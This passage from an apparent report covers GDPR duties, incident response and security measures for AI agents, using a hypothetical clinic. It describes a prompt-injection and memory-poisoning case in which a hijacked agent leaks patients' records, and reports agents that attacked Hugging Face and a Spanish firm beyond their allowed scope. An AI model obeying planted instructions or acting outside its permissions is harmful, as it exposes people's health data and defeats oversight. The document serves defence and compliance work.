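Reading long logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can identify the agent responsible for a failure and the exact step where things went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* tested this on 220 failures from three systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on an older collection of failures from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025).

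| Study | What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | Short transcripts, 9 steps on average | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Long transcripts, 29 steps on average | 78.6% | 39.3% |
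| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Long transcripts, 29 steps on average | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The results for long transcripts appear to rest on only 28 cases, so a single case changes a score by about 3.6 percentage points, and the difference between the two Claude models is weak evidence that one is better. Still, no model found the right step in even half of the long transcripts. Identifying the right agent might be enough for the clinic to decide which supplier to call, but it would need to identify the step to know which email or memory entry to remove.

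The first two rows show how much harder failures are to trace when logs are split. A clinic that can see what each agent produced, but not what it had read, is in the situation shown in the second row. The older collection contains only agents' outputs, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of its failures from them. Part of the difficulty is in the task itself. Before discussing the unclear cases, the experts who labelled the newer collection agreed only moderately well on which step caused a failure.

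These tests used ordinary failures, such as wrong answers to research questions. An attacker who wanted to hide the cause would probably make tracing harder. However, models may be better able to trace failures than their answers suggest. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For one model, a classifier found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of short transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best prompting method. This method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models do not normally have.

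Investigators who know which agent failed may still have a lot of work to do to find the cause. Cai and colleagues describe an incident in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, produced a false report because someone had poisoned its document collection. The logs were detailed enough to rule out other explanations, but not to show which part of the program had brought in the false document. An analyst who used the logs to narrow down the source code still had 1,518 possible entry points, which would have taken hours to check by hand.

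The researchers' tool, Origin, narrowed the search to the correct entry point in all eight incidents they studied. It needs the application's source code and works only where the program, not the model, decides the order of the steps. The clinic's redesigned system meets the second condition because the clinic writes the plans, but the clinic would need the software company's cooperation to use the source code.

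### Keeping logs while keeping less data

Complete logs help investigators, but the GDPR requires the clinic to keep no more personal data than it needs, and for no longer than it needs them. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, accuracy in identifying the step where a failure occurred fell from 30% to 19% when only the agents' inputs were removed from the logs. Those inputs would contain most of the clinic's health data.

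The AEPD suggests that a component serving several activities, such as the language model, should log only where each request came from and what type it was. The content should go into a separate log for each processing activity, under the organisation's own rules. At the clinic, the appointment log would contain the text of appointment requests, the billing log would contain billing data, and the model company would keep neither. Staff investigating an appointment would not see patients' bills, and a break-in at the model company would expose much less.

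The clinic would then hold the only copy of the content, so an attacker who could change its logs, or a dishonest employee, might remove the evidence. The model company could reduce this risk without storing the text by keeping a fingerprint of each input, which is a code computed from the text with a secret key. Investigators could recompute the code to check that nobody had altered the clinic's copy.

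Some useful records contain little personal data. The table in Yun and colleagues' study links labels to records without repeating their contents. The clinic could likewise log that the agent opened letter 4,417 and sent it to a particular address, without copying the letter into the log. An investigator could look up the letter if needed. The log would still contain personal data, because the number leads to a patient, but someone who stole the log would learn far less.

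The clinic could also keep different records for different periods. It might store the full text of the model's inputs for 90 days, but times, reference numbers and recipients for a year. A record of where a memory entry came from should last at least as long as the entry, so that an instruction planted in March can still be traced in June. No fixed period is right for every organisation, so the clinic has to justify its choice based on the attacks it expects and how long it would take to notice them.

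### Who is controller and who is processor

An agent has no legal responsibility of its own. The ICO says that organisations stay responsible for how they use personal data even when they blame the agent for an error. The AEPD suggests working out each organisation's role by imagining the same task done without AI. For example, an agent that books an employee's travel has the same relationship to the employer as a travel agency would. The table applies this approach to the heart scan.

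| Organisation | What it does with personal data | Probable role |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Decides to use an agent for appointments | Controller |
| Software company | Runs the agent on the clinic's instructions | Processor |
| Model company | Processes the text the agent sends it, as the software company's supplier | Processor engaged by another processor (sub-processor) |
| Insurance-check supplier | Looks up policies only as the clinic instructs | Processor |
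| Hospital | Uses the referral to examine and treat the patient | Separate controller |
| Public transport website | Gives timetables, receives no data about a patient | None |

Joint controllers are organisations that decide together why and how to process data. If the clinic and the hospital set up a shared memory for heart patients and agreed on its contents and purpose, they would probably be joint controllers of it. Article 26 of the GDPR would then require them to make an arrangement dividing their duties, but a patient could still exercise her rights against either one. Exchanging messages through A2A does not by itself make them joint controllers.

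A processor can also become a controller. Under Article 28, this happens when it uses the clinic's data for its own purposes, such as training its next model, and it applies only to that use. The AEPD warns that an agent might accept a service's terms or give consent on a user's behalf, creating a legal relationship that nobody at the organisation intended. If the clinic's agent could choose new tools, it might send a diagnosis to a company with which the clinic had no contract, and after an incident the clinic would first have to find out that the company was involved.

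### What contracts should secure

The GDPR already requires a processor to notify the controller of a personal data breach without undue delay, help it meet its security and notification duties, and provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance. These duties are general, and an investigation depends on details that the clinic should settle in advance:

- Log access. The contract should list the records each supplier keeps, for how long and in what format, and let the clinic obtain those concerning its own patients. Suppliers should also record the common reference number.
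- Prompt notice. The GDPR sets no number of hours for a processor's notice to a controller. The contract can require notice within 24 hours and extend this to suspected incidents and stolen credentials. The clinic has its own deadline for notifying the authority, which the next section covers.
- Help with the investigation. The supplier should stop automatic deletion when the clinic asks, name someone who can explain the logs, and report new findings. The Drift case shows why the first notice may not be enough.
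- Sub-processors. The software company must pass on the same data protection obligations to the model company. Without matching rules on logs and notice, the clinic could have a right to records that its own supplier cannot obtain.

The clinic needs a separate agreement with the hospital, which is an independent controller. The hospital must notify its supervisory authority of a breach when the GDPR requires it, but it does not have a processor's duty to inform the clinic. If the hospital discovered that its agent had received malicious instructions from the clinic's agent, the clinic would want to know that day.

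A small clinic will rarely persuade a large model company to change its terms. The AEPD acknowledges that suppliers of internet services often change their contracts unilaterally, and tells controllers to review the terms throughout the system's life and decide accordingly. If a supplier will not promise access to logs, the clinic can choose another supplier or keep personal data out of what it sends. It can also record every request and answer it exchanges with the supplier. These records would not explain what happened inside the supplier's systems, but the clinic could use them to establish which patients' data it had sent without waiting for the supplier to reply.

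## Responding to an agent incident and notifying a breach

Suppose the clinic's insurance-check supplier, a processor, calls at 10:00 on day 9 of an incident to say that attackers have controlled its systems since day 1. It does not yet know what they took. The clinic's agent still has its original design, in which it keeps one memory for all 200 patients and the model writes insurance requests freely. The clinic has to stop further harm and find out what happened, and it has 72 hours to notify its supervisory authority.

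Published guidance on AI incidents mostly adapts older methods. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), builds on guidance that the US standards institute NIST revised in 2025 (SP 800-61r3). NIST now treats incident response as part of overall cybersecurity risk management rather than as a linear sequence of phases. The Japanese government's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) also extends existing methods and lists losses from agents' automated transactions among the dangers.

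### Detecting and confirming the incident

A hijacked agent uses valid credentials, so it will not set off an alarm for failed logins, and the signs are in its actions. CoSAI recommends logging every tool call, the identity behind it, the documents the agent retrieved and a session number that links these records. At the clinic, staff might notice an insurance request much longer than usual, an action not requested in any email, or a memory entry that reads like an instruction. The first sign could also be a call from a patient.

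The supplier's notice confirms that the supplier was compromised, but not whether the attackers also manipulated the clinic's agent, so the clinic checks its own log of insurance requests. Since day 1 the agent has sent 61 requests about 54 patients. Twelve requests, each about a different patient, include medical details that the supplier did not need. Three of these also contain the records of nine other patients, whose insurance nobody was checking.

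Those nine records suggest that the supplier's answers contained instructions to disclose memory. The clinic therefore has both a breach at its processor and a hijacked agent of its own. If it had treated the notice as only the supplier's problem, the agent could have kept following any instructions the attackers had left in its memory.

### Stopping the agent without destroying evidence

In CoSAI's template for dividing roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, while an engineer does the work and consults the lawyers. A small clinic has no such team, so it could let any receptionist stop the agent. A false alarm means a few hours of manual booking, but waiting for a manager could expose more patients' data.

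CoSAI calls for making forensic copies before containing an attack. For systems with memory, its containment methods include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. If staff did this before making copies, they might delete the only record of what the attackers had planted. Even an ordinary shutdown can erase short-term memory, including the answer that hijacked the agent.

The clinic can avoid most of this conflict by blocking tool calls in the software that connects the model to its tools. The agent then cannot send or change anything, but its session remains available to copy. If the clinic has no such block and data are still leaving, it should disconnect the agent at once and accept the loss of evidence. The supplier may be able to provide its own records of the exchange later.

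Staff should not ask the agent what happened, because the question would trigger retrieval and could add entries to the memory, and the model might invent an explanation. Staff also need to stop any scheduled tasks and temporary agents, and warn the hospital, whose agent accepts messages from the clinic's agent.

OpenAI warns that credentials can remain valid after an agent stops, so the clinic cancels the agent's tokens for the mailbox, the calendar, the insurance check and the hospital's booking system. Changing the mailbox password may not be enough, because some services leave existing tokens valid. Staff should also check the mailbox for new forwarding rules, which would keep sending out copies of emails, and replace any passwords the agent could have read there. The clinic should issue new credentials only once the agent's memory is clean, because a planted instruction could cause the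 agent to misuse them.

### Preserving memory and logs

CoSAI recommends keeping the model's raw output, the inputs, the standing instructions, the model version and the settings, because investigators may be unable to reproduce the model's answer. The clinic should copy the memory's embeddings as well as its text, because investigators will want to know which requests could have retrieved a planted entry. It should also ask its suppliers to suspend automatic deletion of their logs.

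Staff should record who made each copy and who has handled it since, and compute a fingerprint of each file so they can later show that nobody changed it. These copies contain the health data of all 200 patients, and Article 32 applies to them too. The clinic should encrypt them, restrict access to named people and set a date for reviewing whether it still needs them.

AI tools can help analyse long logs, but CoSAI warns that attackers may target these tools as well. The clinic's logs contain the instructions that hijacked its agent, and a second model could follow them while summarising the logs. Such a model should run in a sandbox with no tools or internet access. The clinic has only 61 requests to examine, so a person can read them instead.

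### Cleaning the memory

CoSAI provides a response plan for MINJA, the attack that plants records in an agent's memory through ordinary requests. Staff suspend access to the suspicious part of the memory and give analysts a snapshot of it and the queries the attacker probably used. The analysts compare the suspicious entries with earlier, harmless ones, then delete or relabel the suspicious ones. If the attack affected how the agent plans, staff also retrain or reset it.

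This plan depends on someone recognising a suspicious entry. Analysts would probably spot an instruction to send out records, but a false "no contrast allergy" looks like any other entry. The source of each entry is a better guide, if the clinic has recorded it. Suppose the agent has written 140 entries since day 1, 61 of them from the supplier's answers. Two of the 61 are instructions to attach related records to future insurance checks. Deleting only those two would leave any false facts in the other 59, so the clinic should set aside all 61 and everything the agent derived from them.

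The other 79 entries came from patients' emails and from staff. They are not entirely safe either, because the agent wrote some of them while the planted instructions were in its memory.

A simpler option is to restore a backup from before day 1, which would also remove false facts that nobody had noticed. The clinic would lose all 140 entries, but staff could rebuild the 79 useful ones from the original emails. At two minutes each, this would take less than three hours, which is worth it for allergy information the clinic can trust. For an agent with thousands of new entries, or one that attackers had poisoned a year earlier, selective cleaning might be the only practical choice.

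The supplier may also revise the date of the first compromise as it investigates. In the Salesloft Drift case, investigators found that the break-in began months before the theft. The clinic should therefore keep its older backups until the investigation ends.

The clinic should also restore the agent's standing instructions, list of tools and configuration files, since attackers may have changed more than its memory and malicious instructions in a configuration file can survive restarts. It should delete planted entries from caches and search indexes, and CoSAI recommends rebuilding the embeddings after removing poisoned data. Staff can then repeat the requests that used to retrieve the planted entries and check that those entries no longer appear. CoSAI also recommends tracking whether users' inputs have entered training data, so the clinic should ask its model provider about this.

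### Reversing what the agent did

CoSAI's recovery steps focus on restoring the system and the service. But an agent may also have changed things elsewhere, and restoring its memory does not undo those changes. So the clinic needs a list of every action the agent took from day 1 to day 9, including actions that look normal.

| What the agent did | What staff can do | What they may be unable to undo |
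|---|---|---|
| Moved an appointment | Ask the patient before moving it back, since someone else may have taken the old time | A delayed examination |
| Changed a telephone number | Restore it from the main patient record | Reminders that went to the wrong number |
| Emailed a letter to the wrong person | Ask the recipient to delete it and confirm this in writing | Copies the recipient has made |
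| Sent patients' records to the supplier | Require the supplier to delete what it did not need, once investigators have the evidence | Copies the attackers have made |
| Told the hospital that a patient had no allergies | Call the hospital and have it correct its own records | Treatment the patient has already received |

The clinic should call the hospital as soon as it suspects a false allergy entry, without waiting for the other corrections, because the entry could injure someone. A person should approve each of the other reversals, since software that automatically undid nine days of work would also cancel changes that patients had asked for.

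### Testing before restart

Microsoft points out that repeating the prompt that caused a failure does not prove that a fix works, since the model may answer differently by chance. If an attack worked 20% of the time and the clinic's fix did nothing, there would still be about a 33% chance (0.8^5) that five repeats of the attack all failed, and the clinic could conclude that it had solved the problem.

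If n independent repeats of an attack all fail, the clinic can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. It would need roughly 300 failed attempts to be that confident the rate is below 1%, and the result would apply only to the attacks it had tried. A fix in ordinary software is much easier to test. If the software now builds each insurance request from three fixed fields, engineers can check directly that it rejects anything else, whatever the model produces.

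CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack, having testers look for new ones, and then restoring the service in phases with closer monitoring. The clinic should run these tests on invented patient data, with outgoing email disconnected. It could first let the agent draft replies for staff to send, then let it move appointments, and reconnect the insurance check last. It should also review the incident, which CoSAI suggests doing within one to two weeks of resolving it.

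### Two attacks carried out by agents

An agent can also be the attacker, as in two cases from 2026. Neither victim reported that its own agents had been hijacked. The victim of such an attack may have no agent memory to clean, and can respond much as it would to any other break-in, but it has less time and far more activity to examine.

The first victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents broke into during internal tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face noticed it because a language model was sorting its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a compromise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the exposed credentials and began replacing others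 as a precaution. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 log entries in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. A small clinic would more realistically choose a forensic firm in advance and sign a processor contract with it.

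OpenAI took longer to understand its part in the incident. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the newly announced attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had protected itself without knowing who the attacker was, and the clinic should likewise cancel credentials without waiting for an explanation.

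Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced the other case in a post of 14 September 2026, *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*. It was the first breach notified to the AEPD in which an AI agent had reportedly carried out the attack. The agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for flaws by itself and found one that let it change personal data and open invoices. The victim therefore had to consider the accuracy as well as the confidentiality of its data.

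The AEPD's information about the case comes from the victim's own notification, which the agency still has to analyse. It says that one notification does not establish a trend, and that the attacker's use of a well-known language model does not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) describes the agency's advice to expect faster attacks but rely on the same basics, such as limiting access, holding less data and preparing a response.

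### Notifying the authority

Article 33 of the GDPR applies equally whether an agent was the attacker or the victim's own agent was hijacked. A controller must notify its supervisory authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people. The 72 hours include nights and weekends, and a controller that takes longer must give reasons.

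The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, says in its Guidelines 9/2022 that a controller is "aware" once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. Before that, it may investigate for a short time. If a receptionist had noticed one strangely long insurance request on day 5, the 72 hours would not have started at once, but the clinic would have had to look into it promptly. The clinic would have been aware once someone had opened the request and found other patients' records in it.

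A clinic cannot gain more time to notify a breach by leaving its alerts unread. Under the guidelines, controllers should have measures for detecting breaches and should act on the first signs, so ignoring alerts could itself be a security failure.

For a breach at a processor, the EDPB considers the controller aware once the processor has informed it. Article 33 requires the processor to do so without undue delay. The processor does not have to assess the risk first, because that is the controller's job, as the AEPD (2026) notes in its March breach report. The clinic's 72 hours therefore start at 10:00 on day 9 and do not include the eight days since the compromise. If the supplier discovered the attack on the evening of day 8, it acted quickly, but if it knew on day 2, it probably violated its duty under Article 33. The clinic would have to pursue any violation separately, since the AEPD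 (2026) says in its February report that a breach notification is not the place for complaints about a processor.

The notice must describe the breach, including the approximate number of people and records where possible. It must also give a contact point, the likely consequences, and the measures the controller has taken or proposes. If the controller does not have all of this in time, Article 33 lets it provide the information in phases. Controllers often do this. Of the 292 new notifications in the AEPD (2026) report for June, 149 were initial notices and 143 were complete. A further 185 notifications added information to earlier ones.

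The same report lists 418 notifications of lost confidentiality and 20 of lost integrity, though some notifications covered more than one type of breach. Integrity breaches may be rarer, but they may also be harder to notice, for example when someone plants a false entry in an agent's memory.

The controller must also document every personal data breach, including those it does not have to notify, recording the facts, the effects and its response. Suppose the agent sends a message containing only a patient's first name and appointment time to the wrong member of the hospital's staff, who deletes it. The clinic could reasonably decide that a risk is unlikely, but it still has to record the breach, and the EDPB recommends recording the reasons for not notifying. An attack that the software blocked before it affected any data is not a personal data breach, though the clinic would want to note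 it for its next security review.

### Telling the people affected

Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. It doesn't set a deadline in hours. The message must explain in plain language what happened, the likely consequences, what the controller is doing and whom to contact.

A controller does not have to tell the people affected if the data were unintelligible to whoever obtained them, for example because they were encrypted, or if later measures have made the high risk unlikely. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead. None of these exceptions applies to the clinic. The supplier received the requests in readable form, the clinic cannot recover copies the attackers have made, and calling or writing to 63 patients is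 manageable. Replacing the patients' names with codes would not necessarily have changed this. The AEPD's June report explains that such data remain personal if someone can still identify the patients by other means.

The attackers may have health information about 21 patients: the 12 whose insurance requests contained medical details and the nine whose records the agent added. The risk to them is probably high. The requests for the other 42 contained a name, a date of birth and a policy number, which a fraudster could use to pose as the insurer. The clinic would do better to tell all 63 patients, so that they can be suspicious of anyone claiming to be the insurer, although it could argue that the risk to these 42 is lower.

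The records may also contain data about relatives. If a record mentions that a patient's mother has dementia, the mother is an affected person too, though the clinic may be able to reach her only through the patient. The clinic should not send any of these messages through the agent or from an email account that attackers might still control.

### The clinic's timeline

| Time | What happens | What the clinic still does not know |
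|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Attackers take control of the supplier's systems | That anything has happened |
| Day 9, 10:00 | The supplier informs the clinic, and the 72 hours begin | Which patients the breach affects |
| Day 9, 10:15 | Staff block the agent's tool calls and cancel its tokens | Whether the agent has sent data anywhere else |
| Day 9, 17:00 | The request log shows 61 requests containing data on 63 patients | Whether the attackers copied the requests |
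| Day 10 | Staff find two planted instructions, restore the old memory and begin calling patients | Whether the agent acted on false facts |
| Day 11, 15:00 | The clinic sends its first notice to the authority | The supplier's findings |
| Day 12, 10:00 | The deadline passes | |
| Day 16 | The supplier confirms that the attackers copied the requests, and the clinic updates its notice | Whether they had access before day 1 |

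In its first notice, the clinic can state that a processor was compromised, that the clinic's agent sent data on 63 patients to the supplier during the compromise, and that the data included health information about 21 of them. It can also list what it has done. These facts come from its own records. Without its log of insurance requests, it could have said little more than that up to 200 patients might be affected.

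The clinic cannot yet say whether the attackers copied the data. "We have no evidence of misuse" is true on day 11 but easy to misread, because the supplier has barely begun to look. The clinic should say which checks it has and has not finished, and describe the start date as the supplier's estimate.

Hugging Face's public statements changed in a similar way. In the first, on 16 July, the company confirmed access to some internal datasets and credentials, and said it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. **The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English**, a blog post, calls this the right level of certainty for a first notice. On 27 July the company added a detailed timeline and findings about customer content, and it later corrected the stated duration of the attack and its description of the datasets. These were public statements, not Article 33 notices,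 but a clinic that waited for a final account before notifying could easily have missed its deadline.

### Proposed changes and parallel duties

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 33 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, and would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk. They would report through a single EU entry point that also serves other incident reporting laws.

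Under the proposal, the clinic would still have to notify, because the attackers may have health data, and its notice would be due at 10:00 on day 13. The higher threshold would matter more for small incidents, such as an agent that sends one appointment time to the wrong patient. Fewer notices would leave staff more time for responding to incidents. But if the same agent made the same small mistake at 500 clinics, each clinic could judge its own case minor, and no authority would see the pattern.

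The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a way to streamline rules on data, privacy and cyber reporting. The European Parliament decides its own position, and it and the Council must agree on a single text before the GDPR changes. Until an amendment applies, the clinic must follow the current rules, including the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold for notification.

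Other laws may require separate reports about the same incident. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. It covers healthcare but generally exempts small organisations, so it would normally apply to a large hospital but not to a clinic with a few dozen staff and a turnover of €3 million.

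The Cloud Security Alliance also points to Article 73 of the AI Act, under which providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents. An agent that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients are seen first could be. The AI Act takes effect in stages, so a provider needs to check whether this duty already applies to its system. A report under either law does not replace the notice to the data protection authority.

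## The security measures regulators expect

After a breach, the supervisory authority may ask the clinic to prove that its security was appropriate. Authorities in Spain, the UK, the Netherlands and Ireland have published views on AI agents, which give some idea of what they would look for. These documents are not binding, so the clinic would not infringe Article 32 merely by departing from one, but it would need a good reason to omit a measure its own authority had recommended.

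### What the authorities have published

The most detailed document is the 71-page guidance that Spain's AEPD published in February 2026. Pliauškaitė's *A February in the lives of European privacy regulators* dates it to 18 February and reports that no other European data protection authority had previously issued such elaborate guidance on agents. The AEPD calls it an introductory study and lists measures that organisations "could" adopt. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* (2026) notes that it is not an enforcement ruling. Some passages restate duties that the GDPR already imposes, such as using no more personal data than a task needs, and those duties bind the clinic regardless of the guidance.

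The guidance leaves out private use of agents, which the agency covered later in ten rules for individual users. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* advises people to give an agent the minimum access and to require their approval before it changes or deletes anything it can read. The more sensitive the data, the less access and autonomy the agent should have. Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reports that the agency also urges users not to grant permanent authorisations and to review the agent's memory and history. These rules are not addressed to clinics, but the AEPD is unlikely to expect less care from a clinic with 200 patients than from an individual user.

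*Tech futures*, the UK ICO's January 2026 report on agents, offers "early thoughts" and four scenarios for the next two to five years. It also describes poor practice, such as giving an agent no clear purpose, connecting it to databases the task does not need, and having no way to stop it or control where data goes next. The clinic's original agent has a clear purpose but would do badly on the other two points. The ICO promised to clarify what it expects of agents as it develops a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. A code would carry more weight than early thoughts, so a UK organisation should check its progress.

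A separate ICO blog post on AI-powered threats, including indirect prompt injection, gives more practical advice. Digital Watch's *ICO warns organisations about growing AI cyber threats* summarises its recommendations, which include restricting access, managing supplier risks and testing for weaknesses. Most of the advice would suit any computer system.

MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority called agents like OpenClaw a "Trojan horse", because they can open emails, files and online accounts without prior approval. The authority urged users and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, it also stressed that organisations using these agents remain fully accountable under the GDPR.

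Ireland's DPC is the lead supervisory authority for several global technology companies. In a statement of 4 December, the DPC (2026) said that some of them had planned to train models on data their agents extracted from private messages, and that it had secured commitments from them not to do so. The statement is mainly about training, but it includes two points relevant to the clinic: connecting an agent to services that hold health data "presents significant risks", and people who write to someone with an agent are unlikely to know that it can read their messages. The patient's mother, whose dementia was mentioned in an email the clinic's agent processed, is in much the same position.

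The statement does not list security measures. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has sections on six data protection topics, including transparency and data minimisation, but none specifically on security.

At EU level, the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) announced joint guidelines with the European Commission for 2026 on how the AI Act fits together with data protection law. These are not specific to agents, and the EDPB does not appear to have issued separate guidelines on agents. A clinic in another country, such as France or Germany, should start with its own data protection authority, which may have taken a position.

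### Matching the measures to Article 32

Most of the specific measures come from the AEPD, which groups them by subject, such as memory or automation, rather than by the four points of Article 32(1). The table's classification is therefore approximate, and some measures would fit under more than one point.

| Article 32(1) | Measure | Who recommends it | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pseudonymisation and encryption | Pseudonymised users, with one-time tokens between components and for outside services | AEPD; the ICO mentions masking personal data | The insurance check receives a token for one request and cannot tell which receptionist started it |
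| (b) Confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience | Memory divided by activity, case or user | AEPD | A request about one patient cannot retrieve another's records |
| (b) | Retention limits for each type of data | AEPD | A patient's record expires 90 days after the last appointment |
| (b) | Lists of permitted tools | AEPD; the ICO advises careful selection of tools and databases | The agent can use the calendar but not a general web browser |
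| (b) | Human approval at set points | AEPD; the ICO suggests asking before an agent accesses personal data | A receptionist checks replies that contain health information |
| (b) | Least privilege | AEPD; ICO | The agent can open one patient's appointments, not the whole mailbox |
| (b) | Keeping agents with broad access off sensitive systems | Dutch authority | Staff may not connect personal agents to the clinic's mailbox |
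| (c) Restoring availability and access | Rollback of updates and reversible actions | AEPD | The clinic can return to last week's software and calendar |
| (c) | Contingency plans | AEPD; the ICO wants organisations to test their incident plans regularly, according to Digital Watch | Staff know who stops the agent and how to book by hand |
| (d) Regular testing | Repeatable tests with known correct results | AEPD | The clinic runs the same invented emails after every update |
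| (d) | Continuous assessment | AEPD; the ICO suggests a separate monitoring system | Software checks every tool call against the clinic's rules |
| (d) | Vulnerability scans and penetration tests | ICO, according to Digital Watch | A hired tester tries to hijack the agent |

The AEPD points out that one-time tokens can also stop an agent from giving effective consent to an outside service or entering into a contract in a user's name.

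The AEPD's list has no heading for encryption because the agency concentrates on what is specific to agents and leaves out familiar security measures. The clinic still needs those measures, since carefully dividing an agent's memory would not stop an attacker from stealing patients' records from an unpatched server.

Article 32 also requires organisational measures, and the AEPD considers an information governance framework the most important measure. For a small clinic, this could mean one person responsible for the agent, a written list of what it may access, and a rule about who can change its settings. The AEPD also recommends training suited to the roles of managers, technical staff and ordinary users.

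The ICO adds that staff who experiment with their own agents may soon be processing personal data in ways nobody planned. Technical controls on the official agent would not solve this problem. If a receptionist connected her own AI assistant to the clinic's mailbox to save time, the clinic would have a second agent with none of the protections in the table. The Dutch warning fits this case closely.

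The AEPD also wants organisations to control when a new version of any component goes into use. A clinic that rents its agent can do this only if the supplier lets it keep using the old version while it tests the new one. The clinic should check this before signing the contract, since it can't roll back to a model the supplier has withdrawn.

### Evidence that the measures work

Adopting every measure in the table would not by itself show that the clinic's security was appropriate. The AEPD says organisations should select measures because they objectively serve their purpose. It warns against stacking measures without an evidence-based analysis, a practice it calls "checkbox security" or "security theatre".

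Suppose the clinic buys three filters for incoming email, each of which misses 20% of malicious messages. If the filters failed independently, only 0.8% would get past all three (0.2³). But if all three look for the same suspicious wording, a message that gets past one will probably get past the others, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 20%. The clinic can measure the combined rate only by running the same attacks against all three filters together. If 80 of 500 test messages got through, the rate would be 16%, and the second and third filters would have added very little.

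The tests the AEPD recommends indicate what evidence it would find convincing, although it does not prescribe a set of documents. An organisation first defines correct and incorrect behaviour in measurable terms. It then carries out what the agency calls golden testing, in which it gives the system prepared inputs and compares the results with those known to be correct. The clinic could invent 100 emails and record, for each one, which patient's data the software should open and which tool calls should follow. Data access and tool calls are easier to compare than the wording of replies, which can vary from run to run without being wrong.

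Golden tests can show that something has stopped working after an update, but they do not find new kinds of attack, so the clinic would also need a tester who tries to get around its current defences.

The agency's list of methods also includes A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system. The clinic could run the same attacks with and without a filter. If the results were identical, either the filter would be useless or the attacks too weak to test it, and the clinic could not rely on the filter as evidence in either case. The next table applies the same approach to other measures.

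| Measure | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory for each patient | The supplier's assurance that it isolates records | Test emails about one invented patient never retrieve another's data |
| Deletion after 90 days | A written policy | On day 91, a search of the memory and logs finds nothing about an invented patient |
| Human approval | A log showing that a receptionist approved every draft | The share of deliberately faulty drafts that she stops |
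| Contingency plan | A signed document | A timed exercise in which staff stop the agent and book by hand |

The AEPD recommends regular audits of human supervision where it affects the processing. In the clinic's redesigned system, a receptionist checks about eight drafts a day, or 168 in a month of 21 working days. The clinic could tell her that it runs tests and add ten faulty drafts during the month. If she stopped only six, her approval step would still be useful, but the clinic could not claim that this step would reliably catch an attack the other measures had missed.

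An agent that acts all day needs monitoring after launch as well as tests before it. The AEPD argues that organisations should automate supervision at least as much as the processing itself. The ICO suggests a standalone system or agent that monitors the logs and intervenes when necessary. However, it is unsure whether organisations will be able to monitor growing numbers of agents effectively. A monitoring agent would also read text written by attackers, so the clinic would have to test whether that text could hijack it. Fixed rules, such as a limit of one patient's record per email, avoid that problem.

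The clinic can also gather evidence gradually. The AEPD suggests starting with lower-risk processing, or with an observation mode in which agents watch how users work before adapting their responses. The clinic could go further and have the agent only propose actions for 30 working days while staff handled the emails themselves. At 40 emails a day, the clinic would have 1,200 proposals to compare with what staff did. If none contained a serious error, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.25%. That rate would still allow up to 25 serious errors over a year of 10,000 emails, and the trial would not test the agent against deliberate attacks unless the clinic included some.

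### Security guidance and the state of the art

Article 32 requires the clinic to take account of the state of the art. Data protection authorities give guidance on this, and security organisations also publish lists of threats and countermeasures. These lists have no special status under the GDPR, but they are evidence of what an organisation could have known at a given date.

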